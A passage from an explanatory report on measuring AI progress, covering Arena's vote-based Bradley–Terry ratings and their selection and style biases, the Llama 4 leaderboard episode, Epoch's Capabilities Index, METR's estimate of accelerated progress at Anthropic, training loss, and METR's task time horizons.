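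### How votes become ratings

A user types a prompt and receives side-by-side answers from two models whose names the site hides. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each language model a positive strength π and assumes that

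P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Arena reports strengths on a logarithmic scale like that of chess ratings. With R for the rating, the same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

For a model with a 50-point lead, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57% of the votes. A 25-point lead means winning about 54%, and a 100-point lead about 64%. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models can be rated against each other even if users never compared them directly, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fit implies a rating gap between A and C.

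The number of votes limits how precisely a model can be rated. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model. In early September 2026 Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes, which by this formula gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points. The published interval was ±5 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

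### Why ratings can flatten while models improve

Predicted votes depend only on the differences between models' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. If every model on the site improved by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same. They show progress only when new models beat older ones whose ratings are still in the calculation.

Stanford HAI reported that the gap between the top four companies is shrinking, but the size of the gap does not show how fast their models are improving. If one company's best rating rises from 1,500 to 1,550 in a year and its rival's from 1,400 to 1,540, the gap shrinks from 100 points to 10 although both have improved.

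Comparisons across years also depend on old models that may no longer be taking part. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 205 of 243 public models had all but stopped appearing in battles, although the operator listed only 47 as retired. Voters had judged those models on an earlier mix of prompts, which has since changed. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers changed the mix of tasks and retired one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four models stayed. They chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that such distortion is possible but not how large it is on the real site.

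The prompts also limit how large a lead a model can have. Suppose two models answer 80% of users' prompts equally well and split the votes on them evenly, while the newer model wins every vote on the other 20%, which are more difficult. It wins 40% + 20% = 60% of all votes, a lead of 70 rating points. Improving further on the difficult prompts cannot increase that lead, because the newer model already wins all of them.

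The real share of difficult prompts may be small. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If two models were evenly matched on all other prompts and the newer one won every expert prompt, it would lead by just 19 points. Arena now publishes a separate ranking for expert prompts, and has found that they distinguish models more sharply. Other kinds of work hardly appear. Singh and colleagues note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents, and that its users leaned towards software developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

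### Publishing the best of many versions

A rating can also rise without the models improving. Singh and colleagues examined data on about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the version they released.

To count these versions, the researchers collected some 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Models' answers to such questions are sometimes wrong, so the counts are approximate. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

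Testing many versions and choosing the best inflates the score because each rating includes some luck. If ratings have a standard error of 10 points, the highest of several equally good versions will on average exceed their true rating by these amounts:

| Versions tested | Expected bonus from luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

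Three generations of a model can appear to improve steadily even if they are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,500. If the company tests one version of the first, 10 of the second and 27 of the third, the launch ratings will on average be 1,500, 1,515 and 1,520. Conversely, if it tests 10 versions of one generation and only one of the next, the launch ratings will hide a real gain of 15 points. A company that always tests the same number gets the same bonus each time, so its trend is unaffected.

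In practice some versions are better than others, so choosing the highest-scoring one partly yields a real improvement. If the versions' true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds variation of the same size, the highest-scoring of 10 versions will score about 22 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, and the rest reflects users' preference for that version.

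Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered the same small Cohere model twice, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests, and these scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap in the first trial is only about 1.1 standard errors, so a gap of that size would be expected by chance. A company that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this chance variation.

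### Who receives the data, and what it is worth

Companies whose models appear in more battles see more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

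The prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. About 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better answers.

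| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This is the source of the paper's most quoted figure, a "relative performance gain" of up to 112%. The figure means that the win rate against one small opponent, measured without human votes, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of 26.4 percentage points. It does not mean that ability or Arena rating rose by 112%.

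Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena-style prompts. That evidence is weak, because a short round of training on conversations is unlikely to add the knowledge that MMLU measures. The model may still have become better at answering ordinary people's questions. Real prompts from another service would have been a better check.

### The operator's reply

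The company running the site, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its best objection concerns the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues wrote in a summary of their results that testing 10 versions could add about 100 points, but their fuller account of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives about 14 for the same case, so LMArena's figure is much closer to the gain that luck alone can produce. Ratings would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points for testing 10 versions to add 100 points.

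LMArena was also right that the bonus fades as new votes come in. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. If luck adds 15 points at that stage and the model then collects votes until it has 12,000, the bonus shrinks to about 1.5 points. Anyone who looks up the rating months later will therefore see little of the bonus, but it is still included in the launch rating, which is the one that companies announce and newspapers report.

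The two sides agree about the facts of the identical models. LMArena correctly said that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, but this does not answer the complaint that companies could exploit that margin. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies skipped over this point. He argued that letting companies test dozens of models and hide the losing scores gave them a strong incentive to game the site.

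The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share, and gave 40.9% instead. The paper reports 8.9% for models whose code and training are fully open, and 29.7% for those that only share their files. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in early 2025. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. LMArena did not dispute that some models appear more often, and said that it shows the best ones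 more to give users a better experience.

Its objection to the 112% figure is valid, because the figure comes from ArenaHard, which is separate from the Arena and has no human voters. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard by noting that its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation comes from ordinary models, and it might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena conversations.

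### Llama 4 and the reward for pleasing answers

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed that a company could gain much more by tuning a model for voters than by relying on luck. One of the models, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported the ranking, then added a correction saying that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version".

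The operator published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could see what voters had liked. It said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". It then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview. For a few days, anyone comparing companies' best ratings would have concluded that Meta had almost caught up with Google.

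The operators already knew that voters respond to presentation. In August 2024 they had tried to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation. In simplified form, with β for a model's strength on the log-odds scale,

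log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The effect of style, γ, is estimated from the votes together with the strengths. For length, the style term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. Other terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

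Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction for both, GPT-4o mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a later version that also corrects for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Meta's experimental Maverick dropped in the rankings under the new correction.

Voters can also miss errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual mistakes above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. If a developer makes its models wordier and more cheerful, their uncorrected ratings will rise with no gain in accuracy.

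However, some answers are longer because they contain more, such as the steps of a calculation, and the formula cannot distinguish these from padding, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If newer models are better partly because they explain more, the correction will remove some real progress. The effects of style also vary with the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction to its ranking of web-search answers, where it had noticed that style had different effects.

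### The Arena in 2026

Arena has fixed some of these problems. Since July 2025 it has limited how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. Since September 2025 it has marked scores based on votes collected before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that announces a model's score before releasing the model to confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

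Companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, so the main source of the selection effect remains. Arena shares the scores from these tests only with the company, although Singh and colleagues had urged it to publish them all. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models.

In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Investors valued Arena at nearly $2 billion in January 2026. By June, the evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year, according to The Next Web. Arena now has a financial reason to avoid upsetting the largest developers, though this doesn't show that its ratings are biased.

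Changes to the rules also make small movements in the ratings hard to interpret. Arena had been interrupting 10% of ordinary chats, in which a user talks to a single model, and turning them into battles. In May 2026 it began counting the votes from these battles. Their prompts were longer and harder than those in the battles it already counted. The votes also had two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases, but ratings from before and after May are based on somewhat different prompts.

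The top ratings for text in 2026 were as follows. The March figure comes from Stanford HAI, the early September and last figures from IT之家, and the two between them from the journalist 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*.

| Date in 2026 | Highest-rated model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's best | 1,503 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,509 |
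| Start of October | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,525 |
| 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 |

In early September the top rating seemed clearly to have levelled off. It had risen by four points in six months, which is within the margin of error. Over roughly the same period the best score on FrontierMath rose from 50% to 94%, although corrections to the answer key explain part of that rise. Then Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and the top rating rose by 16 points within days. A lead of 16 points means winning only about 52 of every 100 votes against the previous leader.

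The flat period continued only for Anthropic. In mid-November IT之家 found five of its models among the top eight, all within six points. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.6, dated from February. A week later Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, entered the ranking with 1,503 points, the same as Opus 4.6. On the prompts people bring to the site, voters rated Anthropic's newest model no higher than one from nine months earlier. Google's results show that models could still do better on these prompts, so a ceiling cannot be the whole explanation. The ratings are fair evidence that Anthropic's models did not improve at everyday chat.

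Rankings based on users' votes are not evidence about longer work. In June 2026 Arena opened a separate ranking for agents, which uses signs of success in real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files and how often they have to correct the model. 杨 reports that in November Fable 5.2 ranked first for agents and seventh for text, while Gemini 4 Argon ranked eleventh for agents and second for text. The agent ranking is too new to show whether progress has slowed, and Arena changed the definitions of two of its signals in September and October.

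## Indices that combine many tests, and training loss

Arena ratings have no fixed reference point, and single tests stop being useful within a few years. A capability index is meant to avoid both problems by fitting the results of many tests to one scale, so that researchers can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of work by Ho and colleagues.

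### How an old test and a new one share a scale

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. It uses the S-curve from the start of this report, with one capability C for each model m and a separate difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark b:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted around 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way without running any new tests.

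The links between benchmarks come from models that have taken more than one. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath. Suppose that nano never took the school test, that an older model took only the school test and got 30%, and that both slopes are 1. Then each score can be turned into log-odds:

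| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78% (log-odds 1.27) | 19% (−1.45) |
| GPT-5 nano | | 8% (−2.44) |
| Older model | 30% (−0.85) | |

GPT-5 mini has scores on both tests, so FrontierMath is 1.27 + 1.45 = 2.72 units harder than the school test. Nano is 0.99 units weaker than mini and the older model is 2.12 units weaker than mini, so the older model is about 1.1 units weaker than nano, although the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 57% for nano on the school test and 3% for the older model on FrontierMath.

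In practice, one shared model is not enough, because the slopes are unknown too. If FrontierMath's slope were 0.5, the same two scores would put nano two units below mini instead of one. Estimating a benchmark's slope requires several models that score differently on it and have also been tested on other benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

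The fitted numbers have no natural scale, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum. Epoch leaves out rating systems like Arena's because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

An index still needs some tests that the newest models fail. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is 3.7 in log-odds. Solving one fewer would give 3.0, and a perfect score would be infinite. Anyone fitting the curve therefore has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score, and the choice affects the result, since 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9. This is presumably why Tim H's (2026) post is titled *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

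The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. The FrontierMath scores above date from before Epoch corrected the answer key. Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks, and Epoch suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. Epoch tries to limit the effect of flattering self-reported scores by adding its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards.

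### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch's first study of the trend concluded that progress had sped up. The best score rose by 8.2 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.9 times as fast, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Frontier AI Capability Growth Has Nearly Doubled in Pace Since Early 2024*. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

The earlier rate is less certain. Epoch extended the data back to December 2021 for this study and warned readers to treat estimates from before 2023 with caution. GPT-3.5, for example, had an interval from 104 to 122, and those 18 points equal more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

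Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) was a more careful test. It used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built only from mathematics problems, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, they hid the later data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

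On three of the four measures, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine the exact growth rate. They also checked that the speed-up was not caused by companies releasing models more often, which can make the best score appear to climb faster.

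WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its data best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

Epoch cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models for both. Both also suit reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up at all, and these measures would hardly reflect that.

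In September 2026, Epoch AI repeated the comparison using only models released since 2023. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, while the best non-reasoning models had gained 6.

The same data show something close to a plateau. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model passed it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. OpenAI's own update, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 126.0. Bill Gates's remark in 2023 that AI had reached a plateau therefore described that year's best public models fairly, but it was a poor forecast. The intervals, such as GPT-4's of 121 to 130, are wide enough to hide a few points of progress. Rivals were improving quickly at the time, but they were still catching up with GPT-4.

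### The best scores since GPT-5

The table lists some of the record-holders. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's September data. Astra's first score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's revised score and Claude Fable 5.2's score come from Epoch AI.

| Date | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
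| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166, later revised to 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. The top score rose another 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, whose release convinced many people that progress had stalled.

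The summer of 2026 shows how long it takes to tell a stall from a pause using the index. Claude Fable 5 set the index's record on 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about a point lower. By 3 September the trend line had reached 165.3, and the lower end of the 90% prediction interval for the next record was 162.0, half a point below the standing record. Two more weeks without a better model would have put the record below the interval. GPT-6 Astra arrived in early September and brought the top score back to the trend.

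If progress stopped completely, the index would show a first statistical sign of it after about three months. Ho and colleagues needed a similar time, two to three months, to detect a doubling of speed in simulated data. One such sign would be weak evidence, because long gaps between releases are not rare. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median record since February 2024 has stood for about seven weeks, but o1's stood for over three months.

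Fable 5.2 scored well above the trend, which predicted 168 for mid-November with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch calls the score notable but "just one data point". The trend also predates a change in November, when Epoch began calculating the index with a Bayesian method, which estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change moved scores by about one point on average.

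Refitting can also reorder models with similar scores. In the table behind Epoch's first study of the speed-up, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September data, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1, though neither model had changed. Astra's three-point revision and Claude Fable 5.1's two-point rise between September and late October also matter when comparing closely ranked models, but they are small compared with the 24 points gained since GPT-5.

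A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, scaled so that a mathematics score of 170 means the performance one would expect of a model with 170 overall. Lee's comparison, made before the revisions, gives:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

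Astra set records overall and in mathematics, but in software it scored three points below an earlier model. A programmer could therefore have tried it and noticed no advance, consistent with the index. Both kinds of score also come from benchmarks. When Epoch's staff tried the two models at the top of the index in mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own work, they found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

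### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest recent claim of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation inside the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

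METR relied on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes this version. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To detect a change in the pace of progress, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen earlier model, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

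METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not include uncertainty about how best to do the analysis, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

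All of these estimates are above 1, so none of them indicates a slowdown. The size of the speed-up is much less clear. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models, which Mowshowitz (2026) notes raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). He thinks one could argue that public models alone show a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

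METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up itself. The study compares Anthropic with its own past and has no control group, because nobody can rerun the year without AI assistance and rival companies were using similar tools. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident it could rule out one other cause, faster growth in the computing power used for training. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. The lack of a control group does not affect the estimate of the pace.

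Lorica also points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Models could improve twice as fast on those tasks and still level off in work that requires judgment.

### What a point is worth

All these rates assume that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The most serious objection to capability indices is that the scores may rank models correctly without equal gaps representing equal amounts of progress. Whether progress appears to be slowing would then depend on the researcher's choice of scale.

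Mathematically the objection is sound. Let K = e^C be a different measure of capability. Then C = ln K, and the formula becomes

score = σ(α(ln K − D))

This predicts exactly the same scores as before. But a model series that rises steadily in C rises exponentially in K, while steady growth in K appears as slowing growth in C. The choice of C rests on a preference for simple curves.

The data constrain the scale a little. Stretching the part that one benchmark covers would mean that benchmark's results no longer followed a symmetrical S-curve. But each benchmark has its own slope, so a gradual stretch over the whole range would give the harder benchmarks gentler slopes and be almost undetectable. The fit therefore doesn't establish that ten points on school mathematics are equal to ten points on research mathematics.

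A sceptic could remove the 2024 speed-up by counting each point above about 136 as only 0.43 of a point, which would reduce the reasoning models' gains from 14 points a year to their predecessors' 6. The sceptic would have to justify that discount, because it isn't obvious that later points are worth less. One could just as easily argue the opposite. Epoch noted when it launched the index that five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady 14 points a year would multiply the length of task a model can finish by about seven every year.

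If the best models no longer improve, the line is flat whether its axis shows C, K or any other measure that ranks them in the same order. The index is therefore better evidence against the claim that progress has ended than for any particular rate of progress. A record score of 174 from a model that beats its predecessors on a wide range of tests contradicts that claim on any of these scales.

In an intermediate case, the score approaches a limit gradually, so the gains in points shrink but the error rate keeps halving. Whether that counts as a plateau depends on how much the remaining errors matter. A drop in the error rate from 12.5% to 6.25% may matter little for a travel assistant, but it may determine whether software that runs hundreds of steps without supervision completes its job.

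### When the index itself changes

Simpler indices average the scores of a fixed list of benchmarks. They are easier to understand than a fitted curve, but changing the list changes everybody's score. The following invented example replaces one easy test with a hard one:

| | Easy test | Second test | Third test | New hard test | Old average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 66 | 42 | 24 | 66 | 44 |
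| Model B | 84 | 60 | 39 | 33 | 61 | 44 |

Model A's five-point lead disappears and both averages fall by at least 17 points, although neither model has changed. A graph that joined the old and new versions would appear to show a sharp drop in ability. A newer model that scored 60 on the new version could look worse than a predecessor that scored 66 on the old one, despite being far better.

The firm Artificial Analysis publishes the widely quoted Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic work, coding and reasoning. According to Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63.1, Claude Fable 5 at 62.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 61.2. On Epoch's index, however, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points at about the same time.

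However, in a 9 September article about Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the two models have the same score and that Astra costs about 40% less per task. In that comparison, Fable 5.1 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the tie may come from a separate test of coding agents rather than a new version of the index. If so, it doesn't contradict Fable's 4.5-point lead on the index.

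The same article shows how much an average can hide. Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On long knowledge-work tasks, Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than Sol, but its work was less well presented. A buyer who mostly needs polished documents could reasonably prefer Sol, even if Astra's average is higher.

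To measure a trend, a researcher therefore has to compare models on one version of an index, or rerun the old models on the new version. Epoch's index largely avoids this problem because it refits old and new models together. Adding a hard benchmark does not lower every score, but it can still change their order, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

### Training loss, a measure without an answer key

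Developers have another measure that never runs out of questions. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts each next token of a text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, the loss is ln 4 = 1.39, and if it gives each one in two, the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Researchers often report e^loss instead, which they call perplexity. In these examples the perplexity is 4 and 2, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

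Loss has a fixed unit, unlike a capability index, whose scale is arbitrary. It also needs no answer key, so it can be measured on any text the model has not seen. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the team that built that OpenAI model, records that OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it knows was never in the training data. One team member said this was still the best held-out test they had. Weights & Biases reports that the team preferred loss and perplexity to task benchmarks.

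Training loss has a floor, because even a perfect model couldn't know which of several reasonable words an author would choose. Nobody knows exactly how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable. As models grow, loss falls smoothly towards the floor in ever smaller steps. For example, if the floor is 1.70 and every tenfold increase in computing power removes a quarter of the excess, loss will fall from 2.10 to 2.00, 1.93 and 1.87. The drops get smaller even though the underlying rule hasn't changed, so a flattening loss curve doesn't prove that models have reached a plateau. According to Weights & Biases, small improvements in loss can also bring disproportionately large changes in what a model can do.

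The value of a given improvement in loss is hard to judge because loss is an average over all the text, and very common strings dominate it. Getting slightly better at predicting commas might lower the average as much as getting much better at predicting the last line of a proof.

A larger problem since 2024 is that much of the progress has come after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not measure it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of its earlier V3, so the two have the same pretraining loss. In Epoch's September data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7, with intervals that do not overlap. The 6.6-point difference is about a year's progress for models without reasoning.

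The scores of OpenAI's models suggest the same thing on a larger scale. GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on a much bigger pretraining run, reached 137.6 in February 2025. Seven weeks later o3, a reasoning model, scored 147.1. Its gain over GPT-4o was 18 points, about twice that of GPT-4.5. These comparisons are less clean than those between DeepSeek's models, because OpenAI changed more than one thing from model to model.

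This helps to reconcile the "scaling wall" of November 2024 with the speed-up on Epoch's index. Sutskever could be right that the returns from larger pretraining runs had levelled off, since models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, while another kind of training more than doubled the pace of improvement. This also means that a future slowdown in loss would be evidence only of a plateau in pretraining. Models could still improve through reinforcement learning, or stop improving for reasons that the loss does not reflect.

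Few people outside the companies could follow a trend in loss, because developers seldom publish the loss of their leading models. The figures are comparable only if the models predict the same unseen text. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a loss per token must be converted to a loss per character or byte before figures from different companies can be compared.

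## How long a task models can finish

An employer can't tell from a ten-point gain on Epoch's index which jobs a model can now take on. METR's time horizon, which Greenblatt and Cotra relied on, instead measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can finish at a stated success rate. On this measure, a plateau should appear as a record horizon that stops getting longer, but METR keeps running out of tasks long enough to tell whether this has happened.

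### From human hours to a horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer could score. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make software for testing share trades run 30 times faster.

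The researchers then timed contractors, who had an average of about five years' experience and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timings and estimated the length themselves.

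Next, each model attempted every task about eight times, working as an agent with tools, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-curve that Epoch uses, except that Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores and METR takes it from the time people need. The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

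odds of success = (h / t)^β

For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, and with β equal to 1, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
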